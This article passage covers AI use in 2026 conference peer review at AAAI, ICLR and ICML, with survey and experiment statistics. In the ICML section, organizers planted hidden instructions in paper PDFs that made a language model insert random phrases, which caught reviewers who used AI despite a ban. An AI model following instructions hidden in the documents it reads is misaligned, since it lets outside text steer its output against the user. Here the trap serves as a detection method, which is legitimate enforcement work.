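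Easy paper production can undermine even a careful community. If acceptance-oriented authors submit two papers for every exploratory one, their payoff under fully careful review doubles to 0.70, against 0.45 for exploration. Pipelines make that scenario easier to imagine, but the model is not a forecast. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate β or κ from any real conference, and the time units don't correspond to months. The trap exists only if both feedbacks are present.

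### AAAI's trial of AI reviews

Conferences have begun to try some of these ideas. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The AI gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human referee. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, the system assessed each paper in five stages, using a Python interpreter to test mathematics and code and web search to find related work. It then criticized and revised its own review. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

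This comes closer to verification than most AI reviewing does, though the system worked from the manuscript, not the authors' experiment files. In the survey afterwards, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The AI reviews' largest advantage over human reviews was finding technical errors, and their largest drawback was overemphasizing minor issues. Only 13.8% of the referees and senior committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and because every paper received an AI review, the trial has no comparison group to show whether decisions improved.

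### ICLR's disclosure rules

ICLR 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for the output. Extensive undisclosed use could lead to desk rejection (rejection without full review). The organizers used AI-text detectors only to decide which papers to examine, and acted only when a senior committee member found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

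References proved the easiest to check. An automated system looked up each one in bibliographic databases and on the web, but it raised many false alarms, for example over translated titles. At least three people therefore examined every flagged paper before the organizers decided whether to reject it. ICLR (2026) reports 779 desk rejections for all procedural and content violations, about 4% of submissions, and attributes the high number partly to invented references. The organizers alerted the area chair about a review only if two detectors agreed that it was entirely AI-generated. These rules catch careless use of AI, but a pipeline that cites real papers and discloses its role could follow them and still submit the best of a hundred drafts.

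### ICML's experiment and its rejections

ICML 2026 ran two review policies side by side. One banned reviewers from using language models, while the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. To enforce the ban, the organizers hid instructions in each PDF that told a language model to include two random phrases in its output. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, with a calculated 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false alarm.

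ICML requires every paper to nominate a qualified reviewer in return for the reviews it receives. Of the 506 people caught using AI to review, 398 were reviewing under that rule. The organizers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398, about 2% of all submissions, for the AI reviewing, not for using AI to write papers. The trap was easy to avoid and publicly known for most of the review period, so it mainly caught reviewers who copied AI output carelessly. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use that policy forbade.

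Kim and colleagues also randomly moved 10% of the papers whose authors accepted either policy to the ban, and compared them with the rest.

| Outcome | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

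The policy had almost no effect on decisions or scores, but this doesn't show that AI assistance is harmless, because the experiment compared rules and many people broke them. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy, so the ban changed AI use in only about 13 of every 100 reviews. Across 940 papers reviewed under both policies, the scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07. Dividing 0.07 by 0.13 gives about half a point, so even if the detector was accurate, AI use could have raised or lowered the affected reviews' scores by that much.

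Human reviewers decided the scores under both policies, so the experiment tested whether AI help with reading and wording changes their verdicts. It did not test a pipeline that selects papers by an AI judge's score, which takes people out of that decision.
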